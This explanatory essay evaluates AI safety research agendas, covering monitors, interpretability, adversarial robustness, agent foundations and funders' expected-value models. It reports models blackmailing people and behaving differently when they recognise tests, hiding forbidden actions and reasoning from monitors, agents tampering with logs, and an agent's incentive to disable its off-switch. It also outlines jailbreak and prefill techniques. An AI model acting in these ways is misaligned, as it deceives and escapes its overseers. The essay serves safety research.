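For a hypothetical example, suppose that an agent causes 100 serious incidents in every million tasks. It does badly on a safety test, so the developer installs a monitor that stops 90% of the incidents, and ten get through. A research team then trains the agent on cases like those in the test. Its score becomes perfect, but the number of incidents it would cause without a monitor falls only to 80. Whether the research is useful depends on what the developer does next:

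| | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|
| Before the training, with the monitor | 10 |
| After the training, with the monitor | 8 |
| After the training, without the monitor | 80 |

If the developer keeps the monitor, the research prevents two incidents. If the developer trusts the score and removes the monitor to save money, the research leads to 70 more incidents, even though it made the agent slightly better behaved. Stating plainly in the paper that the method did not improve results in separate audits can reduce this danger, while a press release that mentions only the perfect score would increase it.

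Anthropic's decision to withhold full results for Haiku 4.5 was sensible for the same reason. A page of zeros would have been accurate, but many readers would have misunderstood it.

### Whether a poor proxy is better than none

Google DeepMind's team recommends proxy tasks while accepting that they are imperfect. It argues mainly that researchers fool themselves easily, and that an objective task at least gives them a chance to find out they are wrong. The team expected sparse autoencoders to produce detectors that worked better on unfamiliar data, and only discovered by testing that this was mostly false. It also advises researchers to keep looking for ways that progress on a proxy could fail to bring progress on the real goal, and to change the proxy when that happens.

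The Sonnet 4.5 case supports this argument. The 100 invented situations were a poor measure of alignment, but the sudden drop to zero was suspicious, which gave the researchers more reason to investigate and something specific to examine.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did that work, is warier of proxy tasks. According to Google DeepMind, he finds them useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. His team began by asking what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Searching for the direction that produced the most blackmail would have been a mistake, because the rate would no longer have been evidence about the model. Suppressing mentions of tests was not a sufficient target either, since several directions eliminated the mentions without changing how often the model blackmailed people.

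Poor proxies are easier to justify in research than in decisions about releasing a model. In research, a bad proxy may waste several months of a team's work, but a later check can correct the mistake, whereas a company that relies on one may release a dangerous system. So it is reasonable to fund a project that uses an imperfect measure and still refuse to let a developer relax its safeguards because of the result.

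Sometimes the best available proxy is too poor even for research. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to be able to detect deception in them. But the team is so unsure what these models will be like that it finds the problem hard to study productively, and it usually recommends waiting on problems of this kind. A good score on a benchmark built now would mean very little until such models exist.

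## Three agendas reassessed by their own researchers

Researchers who have spent years on an agenda have good reasons to defend it, so it is informative when they decide it has achieved less than they hoped. This has happened in interpretability, adversarial robustness and agent foundations. All three began with a plausible account of how they would make AI safer, but researchers changed their minds about each for quite different reasons.

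### The original aim of interpretability

Reverse-engineering a neural network means using its weights and activations to work out what procedure it follows. Interpretability researchers hoped to do this with language models. This could help with Shlegeris's catastrophe problem, because someone who understood the procedure inside a treacherous model might recognise that the model was treacherous before it acted. Amodei hopes that researchers will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

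Many neurons, the individual processing units of a network, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less natural parts to study than they seem. Anthropic describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

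A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find these patterns. It turns the list of activations, $x$, into a much longer list of numbers called latents, $f$, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list, and $W_e$, $b_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ are the SAE's own weights and constants. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, so a latent can be completely inactive. Each column of $W_d$ is the pattern that belongs to one latent. In the basic version, training minimises

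$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A single latent with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds them exactly at a strength of 5, for a loss of 0.5. Two latents with the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) also rebuild them exactly, at strengths of 3 and 4, but the loss is 0.7. If this combination of activations is common, training will tend to produce a separate latent for it. Researchers then read the texts that activate the latent most and try to label it. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an introduction for non-specialists, mentions "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as the sort of concept the method is meant to find.

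SAEs became popular after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. The most ambitious plan for them, called enumerative safety, was to list everything a model represents and check the list for signs of danger. The list would have to be nearly complete, because a model's intention to deceive its developers might be among the missing items. Marks came to think that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs because of enumerative safety.

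### Google DeepMind's practical test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on an ordinary task, recognising prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something new.

An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations, so it may learn accidental features of its training examples. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that uses only a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it should have to rely on meaningful concepts.

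They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts, using the activations of a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts only sounded harmful. For example, one might contain a dangerous request but ask only for synonyms of its key words.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the activations rebuilt by the SAE than on the originals, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information needed for the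 task.

Other teams got disappointing results around the same time when they tried using SAEs for unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler ones in difficult conditions.

SAEs did prove good at finding things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues used them to discover formatting differences between their harmful and harmless training prompts, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have learned to detect instead of harmful intent. They cleaned up the data before the comparison, so the SAEs contributed to the ordinary probes' better results. In another project, researchers studying false answers came across latents that were active when a prompt mentioned a person or thing the model could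 recall facts about. By altering these latents, they could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know.

Marks objected that the probing test provided little evidence about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better probes, because the test depends on a separate assumption that probes work better when they use only a few concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case an SAE that correctly identified the model's concept would score lower.

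Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons for his change of mind. SAEs had other technical faults, and he thought that if they were a great advance, good uses for them would be easier to find. This is a reasonable answer, because Marks's objection weakens one experiment but doesn't explain why researchers working on several tasks kept finding that simpler methods did as well or better.

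Marks drew a broader lesson from some of the same results. He thinks people should become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole when a method unrelated to it beats an SAE. He still sees a use for interpretability where researchers know which concept they want to remove from a model but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, his team removed the concept of gender from a system that predicted people's jobs from their biographies, without using examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. One reader doubted that teams would often lack the right data in practice, since a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put it into collecting better data.

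### The change of direction at Google DeepMind

Nanda had already given up hope of a complete explanation. He told Wiblin (2025) in July that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be valuable when combined with other methods.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The errors SAEs made in rebuilding activations showed no sign of going away. Networks also tend to "self-repair": when researchers disable one part, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part did. Newer models reason in long chains and use tools, so researchers have much more to explain than a single prediction.

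The team's other, more hopeful reason was that by 2025 models were behaving in ways that earlier ones hadn't, such as acting differently in tests, and researchers could often investigate this behaviour with only partial understanding. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, despite years of work on SAEs, they were no better at suppressing test recognition than a direction that researchers got from one pair of prompts.

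The new approach uses proxy tasks and simple baselines. It starts with a problem that matters for safety and allows any method, and researchers develop new methods only if simple ones fail. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and it no longer cares much whether the result counts as interpretability.

Google DeepMind's team doesn't consider the old aim refuted, and calls it "one bet among several". Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on it, so one team's departure is unlikely to end the agenda.

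### The change of direction at Anthropic

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change in Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly been trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, a long-term project, but over the previous year it had moved towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work now needs. Developers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch problems, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, developers will need monitors that work directly on activations.

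Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, which is a natural question for interpretability. Finally, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the team is continuing some basic research to understand how the effects of training spread.

Anthropic's newer tools have made the evidence more mixed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes a list of activations in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the list from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, yet the descriptions also became more informative. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed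 cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning would miss such cases.

A result from November 2026 casts doubt on one of the original arguments for SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons, which SAEs were supposed to improve on, could be used to steer openly available models about as well as methods that require training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. If neurons are this useful, researchers may have given up on them too early. SAEs are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variety in June.

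### Whether practical tasks crowd out understanding

Some researchers think the new approach will slowly end the attempt to understand models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods need far more resources than simpler methods but have to compete with them on the same tasks. As a result, the projects that survive will be those that win the comparison, whether or not they explain anything. The paper also calls natural language autoencoders a failure by either standard, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model writing it may report thoughts that were never there.

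Google DeepMind replies that a practical task can test understanding. If researchers believe a model's refusals all depend on a single direction in its activations, they can predict that removing this direction will make the model comply with harmful requests, then remove it and check. Members of the team had tested this claim in earlier work. Such a prediction is harder to get right by luck than a plausible label for a latent.

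The team is less sure about the objection that it is giving up rare breakthroughs for modest gains, which it says "might be true". Its members disagree about how much undirected research there should be. The team wants some researchers to continue it, but expects that too many already prefer it because it is so enjoyable.

Comparisons with simple methods also go out of date. One commenter discusses a trick in which researchers force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. This often works on current models, but a more capable model could learn to expect it. Lindsey's evidence suggests that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the best simple methods in 2025, is already becoming less reliable. So even if simple methods were better than SAEs in 2025, interpretability could still become necessary by 2028. A fair test for a funder would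 include models that try to hide what they are doing, because simple methods are most likely to fail on them.

### Adversarial robustness

Around 2013, researchers found that they could fool an image classifier with changes too small for a person to notice. After such a change, the classifier would confidently call a picture of a cat something else.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "dog" and a negative total meaning "cat". A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which here run from 0 to 1. If every weight has a size of 0.01, an attacker can change each number by just 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total:

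$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15$$

That would turn a clear cat with a total of −5 into a very confident dog with a total of 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.04, which is why ordinary noise does little harm. Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker can use a similar recipe:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

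Here $x$ is the image, $x'$ is the altered image, and $L$ is the classifier's loss on the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how a slight increase in each number in the image would affect the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to the image.

The safety concern was that a system that fails on such trivial changes might fail in other ways an attacker could exploit. A driverless car could misread a sign, or a filter could let through material it was meant to block. Researchers published thousands of papers, hoping that small changes to images would be a simple version of the problem and that defences against them would lead to defences against more serious attacks.

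Most of the proposed defences failed soon after publication. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, listed defences from leading conferences since 2016 and marked one after another "broken". He also said that three years of research on generating images had obviously improved the pictures, while six years of research on fooling classifiers had produced something much less impressive.

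Many defences worked only against attackers who used the standard method. They made the gradient hard to calculate, deliberately or by accident, but did not remove the weakness, so an attacker could succeed by estimating the gradient another way. To discover such a flaw, researchers need an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence.

By 2020, researchers knew this and were trying to test their defences properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still bypassed thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, although the researchers behind each one had tried adaptive attacks. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, Carlini was most worried that researchers argued at length that they had avoided the gradient problem when they hadn't. He still believed in the research, but was concerned that top conferences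 kept accepting broken defences.

Researchers had different aims, which was part of the difficulty. Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, distinguished between general robustness, resistance to the worst possible attack, and resistance to practical attacks. A real attacker doesn't have to keep changes to the input invisible, so a classifier could resist every tiny change and still be easy to fool with a sticker.

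Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, give the harshest verdict in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They write that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images. They think language models have made the situation worse because the problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Everyone could agree that a cat with slightly altered pixels was still a cat, but people often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and an attacker can write almost anything. Rando and colleagues warn that another ten years of work may not produce meaningful progress.

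#### What defences against jailbreaks inherited

People attacking language models borrowed directly from the older research. One of the jailbreaks that Smith and colleagues used is a string of text found by an automatic search that uses gradients, much as the attacks on images do.

Developers inherited the rule that a defence should be tested against attackers who can adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues followed this rule when they tested their probes for Gemini. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a stronger test. The company pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks that get past its classifiers for biological weapons. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders combined. In October, it judged that an automated system had met the goal.

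The defences are less closely connected to the older work. Probes and classifiers often learn from examples of jailbreaks, much as adversarial training uses altered images. But they monitor the model from outside, so the model itself doesn't have to be impossible to fool. Years of broken defences were a good reason to add them. The agenda therefore seems to have been more useful for its attacks and testing standards than for the robust classifiers it was meant to produce.

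### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations start from the standard mathematical model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. The model assumes the agent is separate from the world and has unlimited time to calculate. A real AI system is a program on a computer, so it is part of the world it reasons about. It may be able to change its own code, and it is too small to contain a complete description of its surroundings.

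MIRI wanted a theory that would cover such agents. Its researchers hoped developers could then design a powerful AI and know before switching it on that it would behave well. They didn't expect trial and error to be enough, because a sufficiently powerful system might not allow a second attempt.

One problem MIRI's researchers worked on was how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being switched off at 0, and there is a 20% chance its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and disabling it is worth 10, so the agent has a reason to disable it. The designers could raise the value of being switched off to 10, but then the agent would have no reason to keep the switch working. If they raised it to 11, the agent would have a reason to provoke its operators into switching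 it off. The researchers looked for a goal that avoided these faults and didn't find a satisfactory one.

MIRI's researchers had more success with uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, including every digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (2016) described a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The theory is admired, but the method is far too slow for practical use.

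MIRI scaled back its technical research in stages. In a December 2020 strategy update, it reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017 in addition to its agent foundations work, and said its leaders were looking for more promising ones. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The agent foundations team left later that year to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more doubtful that such work would produce significant results soon enough, given how quickly AI was advancing.

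#### The case for continuing

Ngo, who is working on a mathematical theory of agents, thinks fundamental progress is still possible. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's change of direction, he complains that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. In his view, some projects mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians, and others improve current models by engineering. He wants more work that could reveal something basic about intelligence. He argues that if such work succeeds, people will know in advance that a system is safe, whereas an engineering fix may depend on luck.

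He also thinks that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are almost the only parts of AI safety that seem "robustly good". He can't tell whether RLHF, model testing or most governance work helps or does harm. This is a serious argument for theory, since research with a small but reliable benefit might be better than research that could easily backfire. But MIRI has kept some of its work secret, which is a reason to doubt that theory is reliably harmless.

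Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disagrees with Ngo about engineering. He accepts that any engineering project could do harm, as almost any action could, but expects the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially. For example, monitoring a model's reasoning might prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could prove beforehand that it would. Shah also argues that many modest improvements should be able to change the outcome if it is still in doubt. If he is right, agent foundations has to compete with projects that could help within a year or two, and it has no comparable record.

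### What changed researchers' minds

The three reassessments took very different amounts of time:

| Agenda | Time before the reassessment | What changed minds |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | About a year and a half, from October 2023 to March 2025 | Simpler methods did better on practical tasks |
| Adversarial robustness | About six years to Carlini's 2019 talk, and 12 to the verdict of 2025 | Attackers kept breaking published defences |
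| Agent foundations at MIRI | About ten years, from its 2014 research agenda to 2024 | Theory advanced slowly while AI advanced quickly |

SAEs could have been tested earlier, since linear probes were already years old and the experiment needed only a few thousand prompts. In July 2024, Bushnaq (2024) also warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's version of them typically made a model only about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. He thought many people hadn't noticed because papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. Nanda thought the warning was probably right, but replied that nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality.

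A practical test in early 2024 would have helped with that. It might not have settled the matter, because SAEs were improving and their supporters could reasonably have blamed a bad result on an immature tool. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one. Hendrycks, who left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems because he was sceptical of it, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He deserves some credit for that, but a funder could not have predicted from general scepticism which uses of SAEs would succeed.

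Adversarial robustness researchers knew for years that the right way to test a defence was to try to break it, but they often did this badly with their own defences. It is hard to try your best to break something you hope to publish. A conference or funder could have paid an independent team to attack each promising defence before accepting it. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, so this was practical, and it would have kept other researchers from building on defences that didn't work.

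No experiment of this kind could have tested agent foundations. MIRI's leaders concluded that there was too little time to finish the theory, though they had not found an error in it. That conclusion depended partly on the speed of AI progress, which they couldn't have learned from any result in agent foundations. A funder in 2014 could still have asked MIRI to name the results it would need by 2019 and by 2024 for the plan to succeed. Missed deadlines would have given everyone an earlier reason to ask whether the theory could be finished in time, even though they wouldn't have shown that it was wrong.

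## Estimating the expected value of an agenda

A funder has to choose between agendas years before anyone can reassess them. One way to choose is to estimate each agenda's *expected value*, the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 10% chance of preventing 1,000 injuries, for example, has an expected value of 100 injuries prevented. For a research agenda, the estimate multiplies the steps between a result and lower risk, then subtracts any harm the research might do:

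$$EV = L \times p_s \times p_a \times r \times c - H$$

Here $L$ is the expected harm without the research, $p_s$ is the probability that the research succeeds, and $p_a$ is the probability that developers adopt the result if it does. The variable $r$ is the fraction of the harm that adoption would prevent, and $c$ is the share of that benefit nobody else would have provided. $H$ is the expected harm from faster AI progress and false assurance.

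Suppose a team asks for $20 million to build a monitor that catches agents tampering with their own logs. The funder guesses that such agents will otherwise do $10 billion of damage over the next decade. It gives the research a 40% chance of success and developers a 50% chance of adopting a successful monitor. Adoption would prevent 30% of the damage, but other teams are working on similar monitors, so only 25% of this benefit is counterfactual:

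$$\$10\text{bn} \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.25 = \$150\text{m}$$

The monitor has a 20% chance of being used. If it is, the funder estimates a 10% chance that developers will trust it too much and cause an extra $2 billion of damage, which adds $40 million to the expected harm. The funder adds another $10 million for the chance that the work speeds up AI. Subtracting both amounts from the expected benefit leaves $100 million, five times the cost.

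### How the difficulty of alignment changes the ranking

These numbers assume that alignment is fairly easy. If alignment is hard, more models will learn to evade the monitor, which might then prevent only 10% of the damage. The benefit then falls to $50 million, and the expected harm cancels it out.

A second team wants the same sum to study how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. The project has a 10% chance of success, and developers again have a 50% chance of adopting the result. Few others are trying, so 80% of the benefit is counterfactual. The method would prevent 5% of the damage if alignment is easy and 40% if it is hard, and the expected harm is $10 billion. After subtracting its cost, the agenda is worth $10 million in the easy case and $150 million in the hard one.

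| Chance that alignment is hard | Monitor | Supervision research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100m | $10m |
| 20% | $80m | $38m |
| 37.5% | $62.5m | $62.5m |
| 60% | $40m | $94m |
| 100% | $0 | $150m |

A funder should prefer the monitor if they think there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, but the supervision research if they think the chance is 60%. The example assumes $10 billion in damage whether or not alignment is hard. If the damage were greater when alignment is hard, the ranking would flip at a lower probability.

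### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Most funders don't have enough information to fill in the whole formula, so many use a shorter one. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by a nonprofit that gives career advice, splits the value of one more person's work into three fractions:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}} \times \frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

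One way to estimate an agenda's expected value is to assess the importance, tractability and neglectedness of the problem it addresses. Suppose that solving a problem would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, that 100 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it. The extra 100 people would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, so each of them would reduce it by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million.

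The method assumes that returns diminish as more people join, because the first people take the best opportunities. This may be false for a very small agenda. Three researchers might need seven more before they can run a serious experiment, so the tenth person would add more than the fourth. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

The estimate also depends on how narrowly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours notes that a carefully chosen narrow problem will usually rate higher than a broad one. An applicant could describe the same project as interpretability, which hundreds of people work on, or as detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers, which almost nobody works on. A funder should therefore define the problems itself before it compares proposals.

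*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) rated areas of AI safety and security research on importance and tractability, but not neglectedness. It asked 53 experts how strongly they agreed, on five-point scales, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score out of 25. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25, while several kinds of deep research on understanding models scored high on importance but low on tractability. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly found that many of the most important priorities in AI security were among the hardest to carry out.

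Scores like these are useful for making a shortlist, but they don't measure how much harm research in an area could prevent. Two areas can both score 5 for importance even if solving one would prevent a hundred times as much harm as solving the other. The $10 million limit also counts against research that needs ten years.

### Critch's ratings

In 2020, Andrew Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated ten areas out of ten. His main score was for helpfulness in preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He also rated how much a researcher would learn from working in each area, and how neglected it was in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Six of the areas were:

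| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The low scores for robustness and for preference learning, the area that includes RLHF, would surprise many alignment researchers. Critch reasoned that companies will fund both anyway because they need them to sell their products. He valued research that makes regulation feasible. If a government wants AI decisions to be explainable and the necessary method is ten years away, companies can easily call the demand impossible. That is harder if researchers have already published a method.

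Critch's score for robustness depends on how companies decide when to release a product. If a company waits until its system fails only once in 1,000 tasks, better robustness research lets it reach that standard sooner, but the product is no safer at release. A reader objected that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so some of the improvement would reach users as a safer product. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so much that he treats it as roughly the only factor. Evidence about past releases could help settle this and would be more useful to a funder than another set of scores.

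Scoring educational value separately from helpfulness was a good idea. Agent foundations scored only 3 for helpfulness but had the highest score for education, because Critch thought it was the best area for questioning faulty assumptions. A student could reasonably spend a year on it and then move to interpretability, but a combined score would obscure that option.

### Counting years of research

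The Center for AI Safety commissioned cost-effectiveness models for programmes that bring people into safety research. The models measure benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", with a research scientist's year of work on adversarial robustness as the standard. A year of work counts for more or less than this depending on whether the researcher is a student, how able they are, and what topic they work on.

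The estimate was 43 of these years for Atlas, a $9 million student programme, and 150 for a social event at a machine-learning conference that cost $5,200. Per dollar, the social event appeared to be about 6,000 times as effective. The Center presented its analysis as a starting point for discussion, and a difference this large is a better reason to check the model than to organise more social events.

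The estimated value of student programmes depends heavily on how the value of research changes over time. In the models, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, because early researchers can shape a small field. One year of research today is therefore worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when an undergraduate might finish a PhD. If better AI models instead made research 20% *more* valuable each year, one year today would be worth only 0.23 years of that later research. The two assumptions give values for the students' future work that differ by a factor of about 26.

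Publishing the model let other people check it, which they could not have done with a funder's intuition. In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a reader asked where the calculation included a stated tenfold difference between scientists and PhD students, since every ability setting in the public files was equal to one.

However, these models estimate how much research is done, not how much harm it prevents. They account for usefulness only through the weight that someone chooses for each topic. An estimate of 150 standard years of research could therefore amount to no harm prevented, if a standard year prevents none.

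### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied how to estimate the chance of success when nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that researchers will solve a problem once total spending reaches some unknown threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere from $x$ to $y$, and is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, the chance of a solution by the time spending reaches $z$ is

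$$P(\text{solved by } z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

With $x$ at $1 million and $y$ at $100 million, there is a 50% chance of a solution by $10 million. Before any money is spent, each doubling of the total has the same chance of producing a solution, so each extra dollar adds less to the chance of success. Increasing the total from $1 million to $2 million has a 15% chance of solving the problem. If the first $10 million has already failed, the next million has only about a 4% chance.

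Some problems have no solution, so the funder should multiply the result by the probability that a solution exists, and lower that probability as attempts fail. If it was 50% at the start, spending $10 million without success would lower it to about 33%.

In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of an extra dollar, which comes mostly from reaching the solution slightly sooner:

$$\text{value of an extra dollar} \approx \frac{pB}{R \ln(y/z)}$$

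Here $B$ is the yearly benefit of having a solution, $R$ is current yearly spending, and $p$ is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from $z$ to $y$. Suppose an agenda receives $50 million a year, a solution would be worth $1 billion a year, and there is a 30% chance of finding one by the time total spending has grown tenfold. An extra dollar is then worth about $2.60. If the same chance of success required a thousandfold increase, the extra dollar would be worth about $0.87. Making the problem a hundred times harder therefore cuts the value only to a third. This is why Cotton-Barratt thinks tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness, as long as the problem is plausibly solvable.

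That conclusion is risky for AI safety because the formula ignores deadlines. It counts a late solution as a smaller benefit, but a method for controlling dangerous systems may be worthless if it arrives five years after they do. An agenda that needs a thousand times as much work would probably miss the deadline.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, did consider deadlines. He compared safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives in the 50 years after that. His colleagues' median guess was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They also guessed that people in 2015 were 1.5 times as well placed to do useful work on the early problem, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these numbers makes extra work on the early problem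 about three times as valuable:

$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$$

In a second calculation, which assumed that work today attracts more work later, the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable to work on. Each median came from only five to eight guesses, and Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one colleague's guesses with another's could reverse the answer. He reasonably concluded that both kinds of work deserved attention.

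### What a cheap test is worth

*A Quest for Knowledge*, an economic model of research, defines the value of knowledge as how much it improves decisions. Researchers can use the same definition to judge whether a quick test is worth running before a long project.

Suppose that a two-year project costs $1 million, has a 30% chance of success, and would be worth $4 million if it succeeded. Starting immediately has an expected gain of $0.3 \times 4 - 1$, or $0.2 million. A two-week test costs $20,000. It passes 90% of the ideas that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't, so the chance of a pass is

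$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

If the team continues only after a pass, its expected gain in millions of dollars is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 4 - 0.41 \times 1 - 0.02 = 0.65$$

The test therefore adds $450,000 after its own cost. Most of this comes from the 59% of cases in which the team stops early, saving nearly two years of work on an idea with only about a 5% chance of working.

A test has no value if nobody would act on a bad result. If success were worth $30 million, a 5% chance of success after a failed test would still be worth about $1.5 million, so the team would continue whatever the test showed. People who believe an agenda might prevent a catastrophe can use the same reasoning to justify ignoring almost any bad result. A funder can avoid this by comparing the project with other uses of the money. If the next best project would produce $3 million of benefit for the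 same cost, the team should stop after a failed test.

### Steinhardt's rule for ordering tasks

Most projects have several parts, and one failure can sink the whole project. Researchers like to begin with the easiest part, but that work is wasted if the hard part turns out to be impossible. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, recommends in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that they begin with whichever task gives the most information per unit of time. If a task takes time $T$, succeeds with probability $p$, and is equally likely to reveal a fatal problem at every moment, its failure rate is

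$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{T}$$

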